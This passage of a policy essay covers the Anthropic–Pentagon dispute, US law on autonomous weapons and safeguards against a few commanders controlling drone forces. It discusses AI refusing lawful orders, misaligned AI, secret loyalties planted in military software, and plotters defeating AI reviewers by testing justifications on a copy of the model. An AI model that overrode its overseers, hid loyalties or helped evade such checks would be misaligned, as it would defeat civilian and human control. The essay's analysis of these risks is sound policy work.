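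This dependence exists with Anthropic and with any other supplier that trains a model, because training influences what the model will refuse to do. Even a supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause could deliver a model that refuses a lawful request, perhaps because its engineers never tested that kind of request.

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) offer a way to assess how much a state depends on its supplier. They define decision sovereignty as authoritative control over six parts of a decision that AI supports. The table applies their list to Claude, using the facts in Lin's ruling.

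| Kind of control | What the state should control | Who controlled it with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which operations | Mostly the Pentagon, but the contract excluded two uses |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles each task | The Pentagon and the contractors whose platforms carried Claude |
| Version | When to replace a model or return to an old one | The Pentagon approved new versions, but only Anthropic could train them |
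| Constraint | What the system refuses, and when it passes a case to a superior | Anthropic trained refusals into the model |
| Audit | Logs and other records for later review | The government's side held the records of use; Anthropic knew more about the training |
| Action | Final approval, especially for lethal force | The Pentagon |

Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can gain influence without formal authority, none of which requires bad intentions. It can build its own policies into a model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or leave users unable to find out why the model refused a request. Fifth, and more gradually, official practice can drift towards the supplier's rules as staff get used to what the model will and won't do.

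The proposed remedy is to make models replaceable. Software owned by the state would send tasks to different models, apply the state's own limits, keep the logs and require human approval before any action. A buyer could then ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its model or failed certification.

That is a useful question for a procurement official, but the paper makes a conceptual argument, reports no experiments, and keeps parts of its design secret. State-owned software could pass a refused task to a second model, but this would help little if every leading model refused it. The framework also protects the state from its suppliers without settling who decides within the state. Under its definition, a general who held all six kinds of control would have complete decision sovereignty, even though the country would have no civilian control.

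### What rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Her report does not give the terms. Hegseth's memorandum applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form.

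OpenAI may have relied on technical safeguards instead of a contractual ban. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor on the day his company lost the government's business, so his criticism is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work.

Both approaches have a weakness. A technical safeguard works only if it can detect a forbidden use, and a model that labels vehicles in a drone video may have no information about whether a person will check the label before a weapon fires. A contractual ban covers that case, but Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the ban technically, so it depended on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

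The designation also makes it harder to tell what other suppliers think of the Pentagon's terms. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic.

### The government's case

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules, what the armed forces could do might change whenever a company changed its management. A supplier that controls essential technology can also endanger an operation without intending to sabotage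 it. Katsas took this risk seriously, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025 is the best evidence that Anthropic wanted something close to a veto. He said its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's limits. That would have made a company executive one of the approvers during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage limits, and Amodei said it had never objected to a particular operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before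 the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

Company executives are neither elected nor politically appointed, so a supplier that could stop a lawful military operation in progress would breach civilian control, much as a general would by blocking a lawful order. The Atomic Energy Commission kept nuclear weapons out of military hands in the 1940s, but unlike the supplier, it answered to the president.

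The government's argument is much weaker against a company that declines in advance to sell something, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else and its leaders still make every decision about using force. Under an "any lawful use" clause, government lawyers decide in practice what is lawful, and this administration's lawyers approved the strikes on suspected drug boats. The clause gives civilian leaders more control but does little to make them explain how they use that control.

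### The company's case

Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argues that it knows better than its customers how its models fail, and that it should not have to sell those models for uses it considers unsafe. A contractual limit also gives commanders time to plan around it, unlike a refusal in the middle of an operation.

This argument is persuasive for limits on autonomous weapons, because reliability is a technical question on which the developer has expertise. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend this way, since engineers have no special authority over how far a government may watch its citizens. The better argument for that limit is that citizens cannot vote against secret surveillance they may never learn about.

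Anthropic's right to refuse is easiest to reconcile with civilian control when the government can quickly replace the company. Hegseth insisted that he had plenty of alternatives, yet he allowed six months to remove Claude and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it. If only one company could provide a capability in time for a war, its refusal would come close to a veto, even if it had announced its limits in advance.

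### The space Congress left

One can also fault both sides for settling a public question in a contract. Anthropic wrote its limits into its terms of use, and Hegseth answered with a memorandum that his successor could withdraw. Voters had no say in either. Amodei himself complained that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, which was a reason for Congress to act.

A law limiting military AI would meet the main objection to each side's position. Elected representatives would set the limit, so it would be consistent with civilian control, and it would bind the secretary and every supplier. Anthropic's restrictions stopped mattering to the Pentagon as soon as the Pentagon signed with another company. The law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons already apply, and Congress is debating further rules in its 2027 defence bill. But legislators work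 slowly while companies replace their models every few months, and Congress might permit exactly what Anthropic refuses to sell, in which case the company would still have to choose whether to supply it.

Congress would also need frank advice from the people who build these models, because they know the most about how the models fail. In the Northern District of California case, 38 employees of AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would "chill" professional debate about the technology's risks. An engineer who has seen the government try to cut off a company's customers may hesitate to tell a committee that a weapon is not ready.

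## Writing human judgment into US law: Directive 3000.09 and the 2027 defence bill

Congress's main attempt to limit military AI by law builds on a rule the Pentagon made for itself. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write much of the directive into law.

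### What the directive requires

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

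Under the directive, a commander can exercise human judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, then letting it find targets within those limits without approving each shot. The directive therefore allows weapons with no human in the loop. But a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

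The directive does not say how much judgment is appropriate. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, because a gun defending a ship from missiles needs different rules from a drone searching a town for vehicles. But the vagueness makes a violation very hard to prove. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

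Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend bases or crewed ships against very fast or very large attacks.

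The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, the directive's main safeguard, if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. Kathleen Hicks held that post when she approved the directive in 2023.

Software such as Maven fits badly into these categories, because it proposes targets and leaves a person to select them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The Minab strike supports this view, since the known errors came long before anyone fired a missile. But a definition that covered every map and database would overwhelm the reviewers, so it would have to be limited to software that proposes or ranks targets.

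### An order the Pentagon can rewrite

The Pentagon can change or cancel a directive without asking Congress. In NSPM-11, a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September). According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the Pentagon must then review the directive every year and ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A weapon could meet the chain-of-command requirement even if its commander knew very little about what it was attacking.

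Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June that the update would increase the risk to civilians, but he could not yet know this because there was no new text to judge. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

Only Congress can repeal a statute, and officers can cite one against an order from the secretary. A statute on AI may become outdated, but Congress passes a defence bill every year and could correct it in the next one.

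The Senate provision would stop the Pentagon from abandoning human judgment altogether, but a new directive could set the "appropriate" level very low and still comply with the statute. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) is therefore only partly right in reporting that the provision would effectively override Trump's memorandum.

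### The committee's requirements

The committee's text largely follows a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it. The rules would require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment, and commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

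Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its actions. The Patriot crews of 2003 could do both, but had no good reason to think their computers were wrong. Operators may also be unable to stop an attack if an enemy is jamming the radio link.

Systems must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. This requirement suits a single vehicle with a trained operator much better than a swarm of several hundred drones, because nobody could fly them all by hand. If a swarm failed, the safest response would probably be for the drones to land or stop attacking.

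Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data. Whether data is adequate depends on the display as well as the sensors, as the Vincennes case showed.

Systems must record the data and logic behind target selection. This could be the most useful requirement for accountability, because an investigator could find out what the software recommended and why. The bill would have to specify who may see the records and how long the military must keep them, including the model version.

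A new repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might otherwise leave no record. But it would depend on people reporting their own mistakes, which they do not always do. The Soviet submarine commanders of 1962, for example, left the B-59 episode out of their draft report.

The Coons–Reed bill would add an earlier review. Before a system entered prototyping or formal development, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify that its design allowed "commanders, operators, and analysts" to exercise judgment. Including analysts matters because they often determine what a target is before a commander sees it. But the reviewer would still be a political appointee inside the department. Emil Michael held this post while pressing Anthropic to drop its limit on autonomous weapons.

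The bill would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes it. Its largest gap is that it does not detail what this judgment would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. The requirements for supervision and records give the phrase some meaning, but a commander could meet all of them and still approve each target after a few seconds.

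The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September without waiting for the law (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

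### Nuclear launch and nuclear targeting

The committee's text would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The defence act for 2025 only stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. A ban would be firmer than existing law and the pledges American presidents have made.

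The ban would change little at once, but a president who later wanted an automatic launch system would need Congress to change the law.

The text would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, though Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban in a separate bill on 2 June. A ban would keep AI errors out of the president's prepared options, but it could also rule out tools that estimated civilian deaths better than present methods. Requiring people to recalculate every AI-assisted plan independently would probably be better than a complete ban, because planners usually have months to do it. A targeting ban also would not cover the use of AI in attack warning, which is the harder problem.

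### The rival bills

Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced their own proposals in June and July. The table compares these with the committee's text, but does not include a separate proposal from Elissa Slotkin.

| Proposal | Human role | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | "Appropriate" judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" | Targeting records, an incident repository and a ban on AI launch decisions |
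| Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam | "Informed human agency" | A definition of ultimate human responsibility |
| Adam Schiff | "Ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" by a designated commander | Someone accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Covers weapons that can attack without further operator input | A ban on AI in nuclear targeting; contracts with AI developers also fall under the bill |
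| Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs | "Human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" | A non-AI check of AI-generated targets for five years |

Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), comes closest to defining what a human must be able to do. A commander or operator must understand the setting in which the weapon operates, be able to supervise or stop it, and ensure it complies with the law. But the clause on stopping the weapon guarantees human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could weaken this duty by designing a weapon that nobody can contact after launch.

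Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) does the most to establish who would answer for a mistake. It would hold the designated commander accountable however much AI had contributed to choosing the target. This would prevent officers from blaming the software, but it might make one person responsible for a "class" of thousands of attacks, carried out at a pace set by a superior. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, argues that developers are also responsible for what their systems do. The two views are compatible if the law always holds the commander responsible but lets investigators consider whether others are too.

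The House bill has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would apply to any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The word "or" in its main rule is a weakness, since "oversight" alone could mean a supervisor on the loop who never approves anything. The requirement to check each target against a non-AI source is more concrete. But it might not have saved the school in Minab, because the out-of-date database entry was a non-AI source. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the second source to be recent as well as independent.

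The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would exempt missile defence. The need for speed is a good reason to exempt a ship's last line of defence, but the exemption would also cover Patriot, the system that killed three friendly airmen in 2003. A useful provision would require the Pentagon to report how far its rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. This would give Congress some evidence on the main military objection to human approval. Congress would need to read the figures carefully, because a delay that prevented a mistaken strike would count the same as one that let an enemy escape.

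### Who would do the testing

The committee wants the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The office oversees the testing of major weapons before full production and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, so it is more independent than the programmes buying the weapons. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

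Suppose the office had enough money to test 30 AI systems a year. After the cut, it could test ten to the same standard. If suppliers updated each model twice a year and every update needed a new test, the office could keep up with only about three systems. Automation would let the office run more tests for the same money, but people would still have to play an enemy who paints decoys, jams signals and changes tactics after the first attack fails. The committee is asking a shrinking office to test more systems, which also change more often, while urging the department to buy as many as it can use.

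The Senate bill may also weaken other overseers. PolicyRisk's automated summary of the bill indicates that the head of the proposed robotics command would become the main operational test authority for autonomous systems. If so, the officer responsible for using these weapons would also judge whether they were ready. The list of sections in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes the repeal of a requirement that Congress's auditors review missile-defence programmes. The auditors could still choose to review Golden Dome, but they would no longer be legally required to.

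Congress can restore the testing money and should do so in the same year it creates the duty. Otherwise, officials could truthfully certify that the required tests had taken place, even though the tests were too shallow to find much.

### What people in nine countries accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides some evidence of what voters would support. For this preregistered study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers asked about six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each group, AI supported a human decision, acted with a human in the loop, or acted autonomously.

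Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Support otherwise differed little between uses. The researchers describe public opinion as "conditionally permissive".

People's general view of AI predicted their answers best. Those who thought AI beneficial were considerably more willing to see armies use it, and so were those with hawkish views on foreign policy. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous killing. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, though the researchers had expected them to oppose it. The proposed explanation is that some of them thought their country needed military AI because AI was dangerous. That is plausible, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish the cause.

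These results suggest that a law requiring human judgment over lethal force would be popular, or at least easy to defend. Rules on decision-support software may have less public support, because the software worries people less, even though it can contribute to lethal mistakes while a human formally decides. The survey took place before the war with Iran and the Minab strike, which may have changed opinions, particularly in the United States.

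### From the committee to the negotiated bill

Much of the argument over the bill had nothing to do with its AI rules. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June. Kelly voted against it despite having added his own provision, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's decision to go to war without Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, with an unrelated bill on voter eligibility attached. A Senate vote to move towards debate had failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 to pass.

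The House Armed Services Committee's list of provisions includes its own plans for updating autonomy policy and reporting AI incidents, so the two chambers had some common ground on both subjects. In October, Allison McManus urged Congress to keep strong safeguards in the final bill, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its early titles include a section on the testing office's deputy directors and access to its annual reports, and another on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The Senate committee had placed its rules on human judgment and nuclear launch in a much later title, and it is not yet clear whether the negotiated text keeps them. The requirements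 and launch ban described above come from the committee's June version, and the final law may omit or weaken any of them.

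## Autonomous forces under a few commanders: proposed safeguards

The rules the Senate committee approved in June concern how much judgment people exercise over autonomous weapons. They do not limit how many weapons one person may direct, so a general who set objectives for ten thousand armed drones could in principle comply. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that concentrating control in this way would be dangerous even if every drone obeyed perfectly.

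Armies depend on obedience. An order to take and hold an island passes through many headquarters, and each turns it into smaller orders until somebody steers a ship or fires at a target. But the people who receive these orders have a little independence. They can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. This lets them resist a corrupted order as it is passed down, as happened with the mistaken Soviet alert order in the 1970s.

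Obedient machines would carry out such an order at once. A hacker, a plotter inside the government or the military, or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) could then direct much of the force from a single point of control.

Torges overstates how safe armies are today, claiming that no single mistake or illegal order can cause a catastrophe because soldiers exercise judgment. The American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons is an exception. Soldiers have also often gone along with coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Still, a plotter who needs hundreds of people must persuade or deceive them all, and any of them may warn somebody.

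### How far automation has gone

Some of this replacement has begun. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft follow the "loyal wingman" model, in which one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones. These drones replace pilots who could have hesitated or refused. Torges sees drone motherships as the next step. A person still gives the lead machine an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one area, but the machine assigns the individual manoeuvres and attacks itself.

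Everything beyond that is projection. Machines might each coordinate several swarms, and higher-level machines might coordinate those machines, until the only person left was at the top. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the military analyst Paul Scharre said swarms could change how armies organise themselves because robots could coordinate activities that would overwhelm human teams, such as a football match with 100 players a side and 50 balls.

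The table uses hypothetical numbers to show how quickly the number of people falls.

| Arrangement | People directing 1,000 aircraft | People needed to control 300 of them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot in each aircraft | 1,000 | 300 | Long-standing practice |
| One pilot with four drones | 200 | 60 | Emerging |
| One person for each swarm of 100 | 10 | 3 | Early designs |
| One person above all the swarms | 1 | 1 | Projection |

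A plotter may need fewer than 300. The research organisation Forethought, which also published Torges's article, notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could have the forces built to obey him or her personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into the software. Someone with superior hacking tools could seize the machines, or a group with exclusive access to advanced AI could secretly build its own force. All four require AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and all but the secret build-up require armed forces to have deployed it widely. The scenarios are therefore weak evidence about how likely a coup is, but they are useful for deciding what to fix before a government buys such a force.

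### Proving that an order is genuine

Torges takes his safeguards from nuclear command, where a handful of people already control overwhelming force. One safeguard is integrity of command, which means the force acts only on genuine orders. Authentication codes and permissive action links provide this integrity for American nuclear weapons.

Drones could use digital signatures for the same purpose. The commander's equipment would combine a secret key with the text of an order to produce a signature, which each drone could check without knowing the key. If anyone changed the order, the check would fail. The order would also state an area, the permitted targets and an expiry time, so that an enemy could not record a genuine order and send it again the next day. A lead drone could divide up the mission but could not widen it, because it would not hold the key.

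Like a permissive action link, a signature would not stop a plotter who legitimately held the key. It also would not stop an honest commander who had relied on false data. A drone with a hidden loyalty might skip the signature check, so testers have to examine the software that checks signatures as well as the codes.

### Limiting what one controller can reach

Containment keeps one failure from spreading to the whole force. A nuclear submarine's crew can fire only the missiles on board, and American early warning does not depend on a single kind of sensor.

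In a drone force, a controller's key might work for only 50 drones, in one district, for six hours. Other groups of drones would have different keys and software, and engineers would update one group at a time. A single headquarters for autonomous weapons, such as the command Hegseth announced in September, would need these internal barriers more than the separate services did.

American military grocery stores provided a small example of simultaneous failure. From 26 August 2026, bases across the United States reported refrigeration failures, and at Fort Huachuca in Arizona every freezer in the store went into defrost mode overnight, spoiling the frozen stock. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon’s freezer mystery holds a warning about military AI* treats the episode as a lesson about automation. The comparison holds only if a fault in shared equipment or software caused the failures,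 as one would naturally suspect.

Separation makes it much less likely that the government loses most of the force, but more likely that it loses part of it. Suppose a force is divided into five groups, and a plotter who needs three of them has a 10 per cent chance of hacking into any one. If all five run the same software, one flaw opens them all, and the plotter succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of capturing at least three falls to 0.9 per cent, but the chance of capturing at least one rises to 41 per cent because there are five systems to attack. Separation is therefore worthwhile if the groups still under government control can defeat a captured one, but not if a fifth of the force is enough to seize the capital.

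Forethought recommends using AI from several independent developers to build military systems. This will be hard if one company's models design much better weapons than others, since every service will want to use that company's models. The Pentagon has also reduced its choice of suppliers by excluding Anthropic. Using two suppliers does not guarantee independence either, because their models may share flaws if they were trained on similar data.

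### Checking the order itself

The remaining safeguard, soundness of command, covers genuine orders from the top that nobody should carry out. Torges suggests either requiring several parties to agree before the force acts or having units further down refuse orders on narrow grounds such as legality. Nuclear command offers partial models of both. Soviet leaders probably had to agree among themselves, and American officers have a duty to refuse an unlawful nuclear order.

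Joint approval is easier to build. Armed drones could be designed not to operate over their own country unless both the defence secretary and a second official, whom the secretary could not dismiss, had signed the order. Forethought proposes requiring orders either to pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or to be approved by several senior ones, with a possible veto for judges.

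*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the government use AI agents in high-stakes roles only if they refuse to break core constitutional and criminal law. The article argues from a hypothetical case in a Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. AI agents loyal only to the president, which the article calls "AI henchmen", would face no meaningful punishment.

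A longer article, *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), sets out the legal theory and proposes giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language, whereas earlier scholars had assumed that programmers would need to translate each law into code. The idea also has support in the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for others must still obey the law themselves (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

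The proposal mainly covers surveillance, prosecution, policing and prisons. Extending it to combat is harder, because whether an attack is lawful may depend on facts a drone cannot detect. Even for civilian uses, the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) calls law-following agents only "plausibly desirable".

### Two checks that run the same model

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of wrongful orders, and their errors are independent, as assumed earlier, only 1 per cent of wrongful orders will get past both. But two copies of one AI model will tend to miss the same orders, so the share that gets past both will stay close to 10 per cent.

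Most real cases would fall in between. Let *c* be the share of wrongful orders that a common flaw hides from every reviewer, and *q* the chance that each reviewer independently misses any other wrongful order. The share that all *n* reviewers miss is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of wrongful orders and half of those misses come from the common flaw, *c* is 0.05 and *q* is about 0.053. Two reviewers would both miss 5.3 per cent, and three would all miss 5.0 per cent. A hundred would still miss 5 per cent, because extra reviewers reduce only the second term.

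Human approvers have the same problem if they all consult one AI adviser. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models remove the differences in thinking that let people notice a model's blind spots. Forethought imagines plotters hacking an adviser that most officers use, so that it tells them all at once that a coup has wide support and has already succeeded. Officers who might otherwise have resisted would then all have the same false reason to give in.

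People may also stop checking a machine that seldom fails. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, relays the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people then pay less attention to it.

These averages also describe honest mistakes, not deliberate deception. A plotter with a copy of the reviewing model could try one justification after another until the model accepted it, then send that version to the real force, where every copy would probably accept it too. A second model that the plotter could not practise on would be a better safeguard than ten extra copies of the first.

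### What commanders would accept

Torges expects commanders to want authentication and containment, because both protect their control against hackers and faulty machines. Joint approval and refusals on legal grounds constrain the commanders themselves, who usually have to agree before these safeguards can be introduced.

American nuclear history supports this only in part. Presidents paid for elaborate codes while keeping the right to order a strike alone, as Torges would predict. But the armed services resisted coded locks for years because their superiors would hold the code. Both examples suggest that commanders like controls on their subordinates much more than on themselves.

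Containment would therefore also meet resistance from political leaders. Limiting each junior controller to 50 drones protects a president's authority, but Forethought's rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup would restrict the president too, and would probably be as unwelcome as a required second signature. Hegseth's response to Anthropic's two restrictions suggests how a defence secretary might react to weapons designed to refuse some orders, although he was objecting to a private company's limits and might find it harder to defy a statute.

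Forethought argues that even powerful leaders could support such limits because they do not know who will hold power later. A president might accept a requirement for a second signature because it would also bind a successor from the other party. Leaders are most likely to agree before anyone commands a large autonomous force, since a leader who already has one knows exactly what they would be giving up.

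### Speed and rivals without limits

The most common military objection is that people are too slow. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, thinks that artificial general intelligence could make warfare faster than human thought, so victory would depend heavily on how well commanders had stated their intentions beforehand. If Lacey is right, two officials would not have time to approve every attack.

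Safeguards would not have to delay urgent military action. A drone could check a signature in a fraction of a second, and joint approval could apply only when a government first committed the force, greatly expanded an operation or used armed machines at home. The captain of a ship under missile attack needs authority in advance because a ten-minute delay could sink the ship, but the same delay would do little harm to a legitimate government preparing to send armed drones into its own capital. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, proposes something similar, with mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation and more autonomy for urgent tasks.

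Lost communications are a harder problem. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that autonomy is most useful where an enemy has cut communications, but current AI is also most fragile there and nobody can step in. It calls on Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to kill. With expiring orders, a drone that had lost contact could finish a limited mission and then return. The real military disadvantage is that an enemy who kept jamming for long enough could put the force out of action without destroying it.

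Some military writers want to use AI to spread decisions out instead of concentrating them. Experts told Breaking Defense (2024) that commanders should use AI to support initiative at lower levels rather than to run battles from an all-seeing headquarters, partly because large headquarters are easy targets. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western armies may be well placed to do this because they already delegate.

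The advice to delegate fits containment well, provided the delegates are people. A hacker or plotter would struggle to take control of a force divided among hundreds of junior officers with 50 drones each, and the force could keep fighting if headquarters were destroyed. This arrangement would cost more in salaries and training. It would also raise the chance that at least one officer acted wrongly, but that officer would control only 50 drones. Delegating to layers of machines would provide the speed but not this protection, since whoever controlled the top layer would still control the rest.

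Another objection is that a rival may not accept such limits. Torges concedes that once an adversary automates its forces, a state may have no choice but to do the same. The objection is weak against authentication and containment, because both help protect against a hostile power with good hackers. It is stronger against joint approval and refusal, which sacrifice some speed and flexibility. An enemy could also learn the refusal rules and exploit them, for instance by putting launchers beside hospitals, although enemies already use this tactic against human soldiers who obey the law.

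*Advancing human control of military AI*, a Brookings paper with one American and one Chinese author, discusses steps that both countries could take. An agreement between them would reduce the pressure to drop safeguards, but each government would find it very hard to inspect the other's software. It would be unwise to wait for an agreement, because a government that fears a coup has good reason to limit its own machines whatever its rival does.

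### Wrong refusals, and who writes the rules

Elected leaders are entitled to have their lawful orders carried out, including by machines. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) uses the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system that goes beyond what its commander intended. The phrase would apply equally to a system that refused a lawful order.

Shared software also makes this risk worse. If 1,000 units each wrongly refuse 1 per cent of lawful orders and err independently, about ten refuse any given order and the operation goes ahead. If they all run the same model, the entire force refuses one lawful order in a hundred, perhaps during an invasion. Officials could have a way to overrule a refusal and record their reasons, but a plotter would target that mechanism first, so using it should require the consent of someone the commander cannot dismiss.

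The most difficult objection concerns whose reading of the law a drone should follow. If it treats the Justice Department's opinion as final, its refusals will add little protection against a president whose lawyers approve whatever he wants. If it does not, software will overrule an elected government on what the law means. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether requiring a drone to follow the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret it for the executive branch. Forethought adds the case of a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal. The law may also need to change, because many offences depend on intent, a concept that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says courts cannot straightforwardly apply to AI.

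A short list of forbidden acts would avoid much of this. Drones could refuse to attack the legislature or the courts, or to carry out any armed operation inside the country without the required signatures. Officers and lawyers would still judge what force is proportionate in a foreign war. The list would not stop an unlawful war abroad, but it would address the coup that Torges and Forethought worry about, and software could check most of its conditions without settling a constitutional argument.

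Congress should write that list. Otherwise a supplier will make the choice through what it trains its models to refuse, or a defence secretary will make it through the contract. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, argues that people control military AI mainly through its design, not at the moment of decision. If so, the people who decide what a weapon will refuse to do have more influence than the officer on duty, and voters should be able to find out what they decided.

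### What a legislature could verify

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress pay for government AI agents only after the executive has shown, by a specified method, that the agents follow the law. Congress could set the same condition for each of Torges's safeguards, although some are much easier to prove than others.

| Safeguard | What cleared inspectors could check | What they might miss |
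|---|---|---|
| Genuine orders | Whether drones reject forged, altered and expired orders | A stolen key |
| Limits on each controller | Which machines respond to one controller's key | A hidden way in |
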